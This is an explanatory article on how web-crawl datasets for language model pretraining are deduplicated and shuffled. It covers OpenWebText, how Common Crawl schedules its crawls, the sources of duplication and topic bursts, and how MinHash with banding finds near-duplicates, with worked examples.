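# Removing near-duplicates and randomising URL order in web-crawl datasets: methods and effects on language models

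## From a web crawl to a training set

Large language models train on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. These collections contain many copies of the same text, and pages from one site or about one event often sit close together. Dataset builders have two common remedies, which they can use separately or together. *Deduplication* finds repeated text and removes the extra copies or gives them less weight. *URL-order randomisation* shuffles the list of web addresses before download, or the pages afterwards.

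A language model processes text as *tokens*, typically words or parts of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. It learns to do this from a huge text collection during *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. For example, the company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

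Developers track progress with *held-out loss*, a model's average prediction error on text kept out of training. A lower loss is better. If a model gave each correct next token in a held-out news article a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) would be 4. Held-out loss is a poor measure of progress if the held-out text also appears in the training data. Reflection's developers therefore deleted any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in an evaluation sample.

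### OpenWebText

OpenWebText, an early public dataset, had its near-duplicates removed and its URL order randomised. In 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students at Brown University, set out to reproduce WebText, the dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. OpenAI was withholding both WebText and the code for building it. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a successor dataset, OpenAI had included only pages that users had linked to in Reddit posts with a score of 3 or higher.

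Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* includes the creators' account of how they built the dataset. They extracted URLs from Reddit posts, removed duplicates and links to non-HTML content, and shuffled the rest. They then split the list among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel. The Newspaper software package extracted the text, and a language classifier removed pages that were not in English.

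Gokaslan and Cohen then compared the texts themselves, because removing repeated links does not catch the same article at two different addresses. They reduced each document to its set of five-word sequences, or *shingles*. They then used locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar documents so that a program need not compare every pair, and removed documents whose similarity exceeded 0.5. Read literally, the card's wording means that both documents in a matching pair were removed, although the usual practice is to keep one. Finally, they removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, which left 8,013,769 documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text.

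In *OpenGPT-2*, their post about the model they trained on the data, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write that they left out Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it, and that short documents tended to be less coherent. The post doesn't mention the shuffle, and the dataset card covers it in half a sentence without giving a reason, so any purpose one attaches to it is a guess. They shuffled the links, and neither source describes the order of the finished documents in the released files.

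The dataset remained popular after the GPT-2 replication. From February into April 2023, it was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open machine-learning tools. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in a month. These figures come from Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### How a crawler fills an archive

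Gokaslan and Cohen could fetch their pages themselves, but people who want trillions of tokens often start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It publishes a new *snapshot*, or dump, about once a month. A Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this material. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages, fetched over two weeks, and only 0.7 billion of its URLs were new to the archive (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

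A crawler is a program that requests pages by address and saves what the servers send back. In the standard cycle, it picks a *fetch list* from a database of known URLs, requests each page, parses the result for links, adds the new addresses to the database and repeats. Common Crawl's version differs in some details. In the slide deck *Common Crawl*, its engineer Sebastian Nagel (2023) describes a fetch list of 4 billion URLs on 60 million hosts. About 3 billion of these URLs yielded a page. The rest failed because the page was gone, the site's rules forbade the visit, or a network or machine broke down.

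The pages of one monthly crawl link to more than 25 billion different URLs, which is more than the crawler can fetch. Common Crawl therefore ranks domains by how central they are in the web's network of links and limits the number of URLs it fetches from each. In 2022 the limits ranged from 35 million URLs for a top domain to 1,000 for an obscure one. The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners list the parts of a site that crawlers should not fetch, and waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host. At that pace one host can supply at most about 17,000 pages a day, so the crawler has to work on many hosts at once.

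The captured pages are shuffled and then written to WARC files. Each WARC record contains the server's full response, including the HTML, along with the page's address and the time of the visit.

### From pages to documents

Raw HTML is poor training data because it mixes a page's main text with menus, scripts and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, the WET files, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that these files still contain too much boilerplate and menu text. The team trained otherwise identical models for 28 billion tokens each, on either WET text or text extracted from the WARC files with trafilatura, an open-source tool. The models trained on the trafilatura text clearly performed better. Extraction also affects duplication, because a menu left in the text recurs on every page of its site.

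Filtering comes next. Penedo and colleagues blocked addresses on a list of adult sites, kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and applied rules against low-quality and internally repetitive text. This left roughly 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, before any deduplication.

The share of a crawl that survives processing depends on the builder, but the losses are always large. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. Filtering reduced them to 38.8 billion and deduplication to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. Reflection's developers removed exact copies first, which reduced the 245 billion raw pages they had parsed to 97 billion documents, and then filtered for quality. Exact matching thus removed about 60% of Reflection's pages and 67% of the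 Olmo pool, but these percentages are not directly comparable because Reflection's applies to the raw crawl and Olmo's to documents that had already passed the filters.

### From documents to batches

The remaining documents must then be turned into a stream of tokens. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes a simple way to do this with OpenWebText. A tokeniser converts each document into tokens, and the documents are joined into one sequence with an end-of-text marker after each. The training program cuts this sequence into windows of 1,024 tokens. Since the target at each position is the next token, a stream of *N* tokens yields (*N* − 1)/1,024 windows, rounded down, so 10,000 tokens yield nine. The cuts fall at fixed intervals regardless of where documents end, so a window may contain the end of one article and the start of another.

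Other developers cut documents more carefully. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a packing algorithm that fits whole documents into 8,192-token windows where possible. Reflection joins its documents and cuts them into 16,384-token windows, but prevents the model from attending across document boundaries.

A *batch* is the group of windows that the model processes before each update to its parameters. Penedo and colleagues used windows of 2,048 tokens and batches of about 2 million tokens, so each batch held roughly a thousand windows. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model also used batches of about a thousand windows, but each window was four times as long.

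How close together two related documents are in training depends on whether they share a window or a batch. If they share a window, the model can use the first while predicting the second, unless the developers have blocked this. If they share only a batch, both contribute to the same parameter update. If they are in separate batches, the model has already been updated on the earlier document when it processes the later one.

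The *repeat count*, the number of times a model sees the same document, depends both on the copies that deduplication misses and on how much developers choose to repeat the data. Reflection, for example, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens from a set of 13.7 trillion unique tokens, an average of 1.73 passes, with more repetition for code than for ordinary web pages.

### Kinds of repeated text

It is not obvious what counts as a copy. For example, the first row in a dataset preview on Hugging Face is a CNN report from Port-au-Prince after the 2010 earthquake. It describes how a Belgian medical team left a field hospital for the night and CNN's medical correspondent was the only doctor who remained.

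An *exact duplicate* matches another document or passage character for character or token for token, such as an unaltered copy of a CNN report at a second address. A *near-duplicate* shares most of its text with another document without being identical, as when a local station reprints the report under its own header and footer. A *semantic duplicate* has the same meaning in different words or another language, such as a French translation of the report. Comparing five-word sequences would almost certainly miss the translation, but training on it may still affect a model much as an exact copy would. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) presents evidence that, as models become more capable, translations and other rewordings of a text push the models' parameters in increasingly similar directions.

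A second journalist's account of the same night shares a subject and some facts with the CNN report, but it is worded independently and will have its own details. When many such documents arrive together, they form a *topic burst*, an unusually dense run of documents on one subject in a crawl or training stream. An example would be five hundred separate earthquake stories within a few thousand consecutive pages.

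The categories are hard to separate, especially close paraphrases and independent reports that rely on the same press release. Researchers at Stanford point out in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) that even aggressively deduplicated training data retains near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages that are redundant in meaning.

### Counts and spacing

Deduplication changes how many times a text occurs, while shuffling changes how far apart related texts lie. A stream of ten documents can show the difference. It contains three copies of an article (A), three independently written reports of one event (E1, E2 and E3), and four unrelated pages (P, Q, R and S).

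| Treatment | Resulting stream | Copies of A | Reports of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P A A A Q E1 E2 E3 R S | 3, in a row | 3, in a row |
| Deduplication | P A Q E1 E2 E3 R S | 1 | 3, in a row |
| Shuffling | A R E2 P A S E1 Q A E3 | 3, apart | 3, apart |
| Both | E2 P A S E1 Q R E3 | 1 | 3, apart |

Deduplication that compares wording removes two copies of A but leaves the burst intact, so the event's share of the stream rises from three documents in ten to three in eight. Shuffling alone spreads out the burst, but one pass over the shuffled stream still trains the model on A three times.

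Suppose a batch holds five documents. In the untreated stream, the first batch contains every copy of A and the second contains every report of the event, so the model learns from all those reports in a single adjustment. In the shuffled stream, each batch contains some copies of A and some reports, but the two batches together contain the same number of each as before.

Shuffling makes clusters less likely but doesn't rule them out. If all orders of the ten documents are equally likely, the three reports appear consecutively 1 time in 15, and at least two of them are adjacent 8 times in 15. In a stream of billions of documents, a handful of reports would hardly ever appear together by chance. But a subject that fills a large share of the collection will still appear in batch after batch, however thorough the shuffle.

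In its full-scale pipeline, Reflection changed only how text was spaced through training. Very long documents used to span several adjacent batches, causing periodic dips in the loss. The developers began cutting these documents into pieces and scattering them with a *global shuffle*, a random reordering of the whole collection. This changed the contents of individual batches but not the selected mixture of documents. In matched comparisons on smaller models, the loss fluctuated less and training became slightly more efficient.

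## Why web crawls repeat themselves and cluster by topic

### Many addresses, one page

Crawlers track pages by URL, but one page can have many URLs. An online shop may show the same product at several URLs that differ only in their query parameters, the part after the question mark. Redirects have a similar effect, because when a page no longer exists, many sites send the visitor to the home page or a login page instead of returning an error.

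Thompson (2017), in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, found that Common Crawl's April 2014 snapshot held 2.64 billion captures of 1.72 billion different URLs, so about 35% of the captures were repeats. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Nagel explained that the fetch list had contained each URL only once, but the crawler followed redirects without checking where they led. If URLs U1 and U2 are both on the list and U2 redirects to U1, the crawler fetches U1 once directly and once through U2. The snapshot then holds two captures of U1 and none of U2.

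The crawler works through a snapshot in 100 portions and can store a URL only once in each, so one URL can have at most 100 captures. Tom Morris, who took part in the discussion, found URLs captured as many as 70 times in a sample of 26 million captures from the same snapshot. Ignoring query parameters shortened his list of distinct URLs by a further 30%, although URLs with different parameters can lead to different pages.

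The same snapshot looks much less repetitive when compared by content. Common Crawl computes a *digest* of each capture, a short fingerprint of the raw HTML, and only 14.8% of the April 2014 captures had a digest that another capture already had. Two visits to one URL often return slightly different HTML, for instance because the page displays the current time.

Common Crawl has since reduced this kind of repetition. Its database flags URLs that return identical content or redirect to a known page, and the crawler visits them less often. By October 2017, repeated URLs made up only 1–2% of a monthly crawl.

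### Reprints and mirrors

Copies at unrelated addresses are harder for a crawler to avoid. A news agency may sell one report to dozens of outlets, and each publishes it on its own site, perhaps with a new headline or without the last paragraph.

*From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) reports duplication in 5.8 million Armenian news articles from a crawl that ran from 2011 to 2026. Removing exact duplicates cut the collection by 6.5%, and removing near-duplicates cut the remainder by another 16.9%, for a total of 22.4%. Most of the overlap probably comes from syndication. Shared menus and footers can explain little of it, because the crawl's operator stored the articles as database records with separate fields for title and body. Near-duplicates outnumbered exact duplicates by more than two to one, which suggests that outlets usually change something when they reprint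 a story.

The number of near-duplicates found depends on how much difference between documents the method allows. Arakelyan and colleagues used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shingles two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. They set their threshold at about 0.72, below the more common 0.8, because reprinted news often scores below 0.8.

Other kinds of text get copied across sites too. *Olmo 3* mentions documents that appear on several domains with only the header or footer changed. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a research paper that exists as both a preprint and a conference publication, with small editorial differences. Even a single version can produce two texts if one dataset builder extracts it from a PDF and another from HTML.

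### Templates and licences

Pages with different articles can share a good deal of text, such as a site's navigation bar or a standard copyright notice. Comparing whole documents misses most of this repetition because the shared text is usually a small part of each page.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition remains after near-duplicate documents are removed. They split the remaining documents into lines and counted how often each line occurred across the corpus. Only 54.2% of the text was in lines that occurred once, while 21.8% was in lines that occurred two to four times and 11.1% in lines that occurred more than 20 times. When they split the documents into sentences instead, the share of unique text fell to 42.9%.

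The researchers then looked at samples by hand. The most frequent passages were mostly templates, navigation elements, advertisements, automatically generated messages, and copyright and licence statements. Passages with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and text kept between versions of a document. Among passages with similar frequencies, long ones were more often complete templates or copied blocks, whereas many short ones were titles or common phrases that different people could have written independently.

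### Spam networks

Some people copy text to fill pages that exist only to attract clicks or links. Ardi and Heidemann developed hashing methods to find such reuse and tested them on part of Common Crawl. They describe "bad neighborhoods", clusters of pages where copied content is frequent.

A spam network can also take up a noticeable part of a crawl. In October 2017, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a large cluster of sites that linked to one another. It fetched 56 million pages from the cluster, about 1.5% of that month's 3.6 billion (Nagel, 2017, *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*). These pages came from 70,000 domains, less than 0.3% of the domains in the crawl, so the average spam domain supplied 800 pages, nearly six times the average for the whole crawl. Nagel did not measure how much text the pages shared, so these figures do not give a duplication rate.

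The unfetched part of the network was far larger. Links on crawled pages pointed to 2.25 billion hosts on about 300,000 spam domains; the entire link graph had 5.1 billion hosts. For each new subdomain, the crawler has to look up the server's network address in DNS and request robots.txt, so a network with billions of subdomains can waste a lot of the crawler's time.

Common Crawl's *November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced the first active measures against spam, including penalties for spam domains. The crawler also began to limit the number of subdomains per domain. Until then, Common Crawl had directed its crawler towards relevant pages without trying to exclude spam, which it considered a legitimate object of research. To find new spam clusters, Nagel looks for obscure domains with implausibly many subdomains. In 2021, one domain ranked about 33.8 millionth by centrality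 but had almost a million known subdomains. Blogspot.com had over five million, but it ranked 24th, as expected for a popular blogging service.

### Pages that return in later snapshots

An archive like Common Crawl's would contain many duplicates even without reprints or spam, because the crawler revisits pages it has already captured. Tristan Thrush of Hugging Face wanted to know how the crawler chooses which pages to revisit, since he was planning a language model that would keep learning from new snapshots. His exchange with Nagel, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022), describes the procedure fairly completely.

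The crawler's database stores a page score for each known URL, along with when the crawler last fetched it, when it last saw a link to it, and whether the fetch succeeded. Before each crawl, a program computes a second score that decides whether the URL is due for a visit. In simplified form:

score = page score + *a* × (days since last fetch) − *b* × (days since last seen) − penalties

Here *a* and *b* are small positive numbers. URLs that the crawler has never visited get a larger bonus, and URLs whose page was missing or unchanged at the last visit get penalties. The program skips URLs whose score is below a threshold. It sorts the rest by score and takes the highest-scoring URLs from each host and domain, up to the limit for each.

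The page score depends largely on a domain's *harmonic centrality*, a measure of how easily one can reach it by following links. Every other domain contributes one divided by its distance, so a domain one link away adds 1, one two links away adds a half, and one with no path to it adds nothing. Common Crawl used PageRank in its early years but has used harmonic centrality since 2017 because link spammers find it harder to manipulate. Nagel's team computes the rankings from three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three.

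Some pages return in almost every crawl because their scores are high enough for them to qualify again immediately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a page qualifies for fetching when its page score plus 0.01 for each day since its last fetch reaches 1. A page with a score of 1.2 qualifies immediately after every visit. A page with a score of 0.4 has to wait 60 days, so it can appear in every second monthly crawl at most. As long as there is room within the crawl's limits, each snapshot will contain another copy of the first page.

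According to *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026), the crawler now estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely or never change. This should reduce exact duplicates in new snapshots, but older snapshots still contain them.

Sites persist much longer than individual pages. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) modelled the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample while some of the contents disappear and are replaced. If all domains behaved alike, the overlap between two crawls would shrink towards zero as the time between them grew. This did not happen in Common Crawl's data for 2020–2025, and the model fitted much better with a core of domains, estimated at about 40% of the total, that never disappear and appear in every crawl.

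That figure does not mean that 40% of pages return every month. *ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a separate collection of web pages, compared Common Crawl's July and August 2022 snapshots and found that they shared many domains but few URLs.

Most URLs in a snapshot have appeared in earlier ones. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 668 million new URLs among 2.16 billion pages, or 31%. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 479 million among 2.10 billion, or 23%. A URL missing from the previous month's snapshot is not new if it appeared in any earlier one. These counts can be wrong. Vaughan, Nagel and Grey (2024), in *November 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available*, first reported 2.62 billion new URLs, nearly the whole snapshot, and later corrected the number to 979 million.

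### What duplication rates measure

Published duplication rates range from about 1% to more than 70%, in large part because there is no standard definition of a near-duplicate. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes strict definitions, under which two pages may differ only in details such as session IDs, timestamps or visitor counts. A looser definition allows small content changes as long as a searcher would get the same information from both pages.

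The measured overlap between crawls also depends on what is compared. On its statistics page, Common Crawl compares the digests of different monthly crawls and finds an overlap about as small as the method's 1% error. These digests cover the raw HTML, so a new advertisement or date changes a page's digest even when the article stays the same. The snapshots may therefore share more material than the overlap suggests.

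In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) got a very different result when they compared extracted text. They took Japanese pages from 21 Common Crawl snapshots collected between 2020 and 2023, filtered them for quality and looked for near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that estimates Jaccard similarity from short signatures. Of 646 million pages, 186 million remained. When two pages matched, they kept the newer one, and fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 survived. Most pages captured around 2020 therefore had a close match later in the collection, although some matches will have been reprints on other sites rather than later captures of the same page.

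The number of snapshots strongly affects the duplicate rate. If a collection contains three captures of every text, two thirds of its documents are duplicates, even if no site ever copied another. *Olmo 3* reports that 67% of documents across 104 snapshots were exact duplicates, which works out at about three documents per distinct text on average. Some texts will have occurred once and others thousands of times. A MinHash search then classed 23% of the remaining documents as near-duplicates.

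Dataset builders who compare only some of the snapshots find fewer copies. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (Han, Jian and colleagues, 2024) searched for near-duplicates among mathematical pages within each of 44 snapshots and between neighbouring ones, which reduced 9.5 billion pages to 5.4 billion. Removing repeated URLs among snapshots from the same year then cut another 1.5 billion pages. The text comparison had missed these because their content had changed too much or the captures were too far apart. *FLUX* (2026) used just two snapshots, matched short word sequences and discarded about 34% of the data.

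| Source | Collection | What counts as a repeat | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | One snapshot, April 2014 | Same URL | 34.9% of captures |
| Thompson | One snapshot, April 2014 | Same raw HTML | 14.8% of captures |
| *FLUX* | Two snapshots | Word sequences already seen | 34% of data by size |
| Han and colleagues | Mathematical pages, 44 snapshots | Similar text in the same or a neighbouring snapshot | 43% of pages |
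| Okazaki and colleagues | Filtered Japanese pages, 21 snapshots | Similar text in any snapshot | 71% of pages |
| *Olmo 3* | Filtered English pages, 104 snapshots | Identical extracted text | 67% of documents |
| *Olmo 3* | The same pages without exact copies | Similar text, compared within 32 parts of the data | 23% of documents |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | Armenian news, 2011–2026 | Identical or similar text | 22% of documents |

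These rates don't establish a trend because they come from different kinds of crawl. The 2014 rates come from a crawler with a redirect problem, the Olmo 3 rates cover more than a decade of revisits, and the Armenian rate comes from a crawl of news sites alone. Khan and colleagues quote an estimate that 14% to 52% of Common Crawl consists of near-duplicates, but some of the results above fall outside that range.

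### How related pages end up together

The simplest reason pages on one subject end up together is that crawlers work site by site. Common Crawl's crawler needs a DNS lookup and a copy of robots.txt for each host, so it keeps up to 100 or 200 of the host's URLs together to avoid repeating that work. It shuffles the captured pages before saving them, but a crawler without that step would write long runs of recipes, match reports or court decisions, depending on the site.

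Links add to the effect because people tend to link to related pages. A crawler that starts from a few pages and follows their links will stay near their subject for some time. The German Academic Web, an archive that Paris and colleagues also studied, started from about 150 home pages of German academic institutions. Its crawler followed links breadth-first, fetching everything one link away from those home pages before moving on to pages two links away.

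In the exchange *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (2016), Nagel explained that Common Crawl's crawler did not follow links directly, in order to limit duplicates and spam. By 2023, Common Crawl had three main sources of URLs. About 4 billion came from links on pages in the preceding crawl, and another 4 billion came from *sitemaps*, lists of addresses that site owners publish for crawlers. A further 1.5 billion came from a one-day preliminary crawl that started at the home pages of 40 million sites.

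Home pages and sitemaps both give new material an advantage. A newspaper's home page mostly links to the day's stories, and the scoring formula gives unvisited URLs a bonus. If a major event happens just before the preliminary crawl, thousands of newspapers will be linking to stories about it that day. Even if each site contributes only a few articles, the snapshot will contain far more about the event than one from two months earlier.

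### The news crawl

A monthly crawl is poorly suited to news. The main crawler works in large batches, so it may find a link to a breaking story but not fetch the page until the next crawl, by which time the site may have rewritten or removed it. In 2016 Common Crawl therefore started a separate news crawler that follows news feeds and sitemaps. According to Nagel, it uses StormCrawler, which processes links as a continuous stream rather than in batches. Common Crawl also publishes the results continuously.

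This makes the news archive more useful for studying events, but also more clustered. If a builder reads the files in release order, consecutive pages will tend to come from the same days and cover the same stories. They will also include many agency reports that several sites published at once, so near-duplicates will appear alongside independent articles about the same event.

### Telling a burst from a busy day

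Coverage of any subject rises and falls, so a definition of a topic burst must distinguish a surge from ordinary variation. In 2002, Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed an influential model in which a stream of documents switches between a normal state, where a subject has its usual share, and one or more burst states, where its share is higher. An algorithm finds the sequence of states that best explains the data. It applies a penalty to each switch to a higher state, so that not every small rise counts as a burst.

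For a crawl, one could divide the pages into batches and count those on the subject. Suppose the normal share is *p*₀ and the share during a burst is *p*₁. If *r* of the *d* pages in a batch are on the subject, the evidence for a burst in that batch is

*r* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*d* − *r*) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

If earthquake stories normally make up 1% of pages and a burst doubles this to 2%, 30 earthquake stories in a batch of 1,000 pages give a score of about 10.9. With 100 batches and Kleinberg's standard setting, the penalty for entering the burst state is ln 100, or about 4.6, so this batch alone is enough to trigger it. Fifteen stories score only about 0.4, so it would take 12 such batches in a row to outweigh the penalty.

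Coverage of COVID-19, for example, rose within weeks in early 2020 from almost nothing to a large part of the world's news, and it stayed high for months. Kleinberg's model can represent this with several burst states, each with a higher share of coverage than the last, so that a short peak can occur within a longer period of heavy coverage.

### Slow drift

The content of web crawls also changes gradually. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) grouped documents by year and compared each year with 2013 in three pretraining datasets built from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (ending in 2022) and Nemotron-CC (ending in 2024).

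In all three datasets, documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of subjects moved further from that of 2013 almost every year, as did the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Language models were also used to convert each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average embedding for each year moved steadily away from its starting point, in some cases by as much as the distance between two different datasets.

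Some of the drift comes from the crawler rather than the web. The sharpest change in subjects came in 2017, when Common Crawl added URLs within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two datasets. Quality filters are a less likely explanation, because the average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed over the years.

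In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It then rose sharply and kept rising, rather than subsiding as a burst would.

To test whether the drift affects language models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each dataset. They tested every model on every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year. The extra loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily as the gap between years widened. It was also larger when models trained on older text were tested on newer text than the other way round. This direction matters in practice because people use models after their training data ends.

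In a further experiment, models trained only on the latest five years of FineWeb usually predicted the following year's web text and medical abstracts better than models trained on everything up to that point. Scientific papers from arXiv showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest sampling old text less as it ages rather than discarding it. They found a similar pattern in benchmarks. Across 19 models and 12 dated test sets, a model's score on the latest year predicted its next score with about one third less error than its average over all earlier years did.

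Yearly averages show drift but hide most bursts. If a subject takes up 10% of a crawl for one week and 1% for the rest of the year, its yearly share is still below 1.2%. Shuffling the pages within a single snapshot can scatter a one-week burst, but it doesn't remove drift, since pages from 2013 and 2025 will still be far apart in the training stream unless the builder also mixes the snapshots.

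## Finding near-duplicates with hashes and embeddings

Fingerprints of whole pages, such as Common Crawl's digests, find exact copies but miss near-duplicates, as a textbook page from Stanford NLP points out. Comparing every pair of documents directly is impractical because a billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs.

MinHash avoids both problems. It reduces each document to a short list of numbers, and a program then compares only documents whose lists partly match. Andrei Broder introduced it in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages, and according to *Merlin* (2026), it remains the dominant method for deduplicating pretraining data.

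### From text to shingles

Before comparing documents, dataset builders remove differences that don't matter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes how text for RefinedWeb, a web dataset behind the Falcon models, was converted to lower case, stripped of punctuation and accents, and given standard spacing. These changes are used only for the comparison, and the documents that are kept retain their original text.

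A program then slides a window of *k* words over the text and records the words at each position as a shingle. A text of *W* words has *W* − *k* + 1 positions, so a 400-word story has 396 five-word shingles if none repeats. The program keeps the shingles as a set, so a shingle that occurs ten times counts once.

FineWeb makes each shingle from five words, RefinedWeb from five tokens, and the multilingual dataset described in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) from five characters. An edit lowers the Jaccard similarity more when the shingles are longer. Changing one word in the middle of the 400-word story alters five five-word shingles, which lowers the similarity to 0.975. With 13-word shingles, the same edit alters 13 of them and lowers the similarity to 0.935.

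### Minimum hashes

The headlines "Floods close the main bridge in Leeds today" and "Floods close the main bridge in Leeds tonight" each have four five-word shingles. They share three and have five different shingles between them, so their similarity *s* is 3/5, or 0.6.

A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. MinHash applies the function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest number. The table shows invented values for two hash functions.

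| Shingle | Headline | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods close the main bridge | Both | 61 | 52 |
| close the main bridge in | Both | 17 | 70 |
| the main bridge in Leeds | Both | 45 | 38 |
| main bridge in Leeds today | First only | 80 | 11 |
| main bridge in Leeds tonight | Second only | 23 | 64 |

Under the first hash function, both headlines have a minimum of 17, so they match. Under the second, their minimums are 11 and 38, so they don't. The headlines match only when both contain the shingle with the smallest number of all five, because that number is then the minimum for both. A good hash function is equally likely to give the smallest number to any of the five shingles, and the headlines share three of them, so the chance of a match is 3/5.

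The same reasoning works for any two documents. The smallest number among all their shingles is equally likely to belong to each one, so the probability that it belongs to a shared shingle is the number of shared shingles divided by the total. That is the Jaccard similarity. (Two different shingles can occasionally get the same number, but with large hash values this is rare enough to ignore.)

One match or mismatch is weak evidence of how similar two documents are, so the program repeats the procedure with many hash functions. The list of minimums is the document's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates *s*. If the true similarity is 0.75, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 with 112 hash functions and about 0.14 with ten.

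### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but there are still far too many pairs to compare them all. *Banding* avoids most of these comparisons. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* hashes, and two documents become a candidate pair if their signatures match on every hash in at least one band. For each band, the program sorts the documents by their hashes in that band, which puts matching documents next to each other.

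Two documents agree on one hash with probability *s*, and on all *r* hashes in a band with probability *s*^*r*. They therefore fail to match in a given band with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and in all the bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The probability that they match in at least one band is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

Adding hashes to each band makes two documents less likely to match in that band, while adding bands gives them more chances to match. The probability of a match follows an S-shaped curve as similarity increases, so matches are rare at low similarity and nearly certain at high similarity.

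For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes to target documents that were at least 75% similar. RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20, which takes 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | over 99% |
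| 0.85 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The two settings are almost equally likely to catch a pair with a similarity of 0.75, but the larger one has a much sharper cut-off, so it misses fewer pairs above that threshold and wrongly matches fewer below it. The FineWeb team decided that the improvement wasn't worth computing and storing 80 times as many hashes.

Both teams treated every pair that matched in a band as duplicates. Other pipelines check the candidates first. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* also uses 14 bands of 8, but accepts a pair only if the complete signatures give an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses MinHash as a low-compute first pass, then computes the *edit distance* between candidates, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one token sequence into the other. Such a check can reject false matches, but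 it can't recover pairs that the banding missed. The RefinedWeb team skipped this step because they prioritised catching as many duplicates as possible.

### An agency story and its copies

Suppose a news agency sends out a 400-word story and other sites publish it with various changes. The table gives each version's similarity to the original, measured with five-word shingles, and the chance of finding the match under each setting.

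| Version | Shared shingles / all shingles | Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed in the middle | 391 / 401 | 0.975 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 words added at the end | 396 / 496 | 0.80 | 92% | 99% |
| Last 100 words cut | 296 / 396 | 0.75 | 76% | 74% |
| 200 words added at the end | 396 / 596 | 0.66 | 42% | 12% |
| 20 words changed throughout | 296 / 496 | 0.60 | 20% | 1% |

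Deduplication almost certainly removes a copy with one changed word. A copy with 200 added words will probably remain in the dataset, even though it contains the whole agency story. The 9,000-hash setting is less likely to detect this longer copy because its similarity is below the threshold, where a steeper curve means fewer matches.

Small edits scattered through a document reduce shingle overlap the most for their size. Changing 20 well-separated words in a 400-word document alters 5% of the text but breaks 100 of its 396 five-word shingles. The edit distance would be only 20 substitutions, but a pipeline that first filters pairs with MinHash would rarely compute it.

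If another journalist writes a separate 400-word report on the same event and uses the same 20-word quotation, the two reports share 16 of 776 shingles, a similarity of about 0.02. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the chance of a match is less than one in a trillion.

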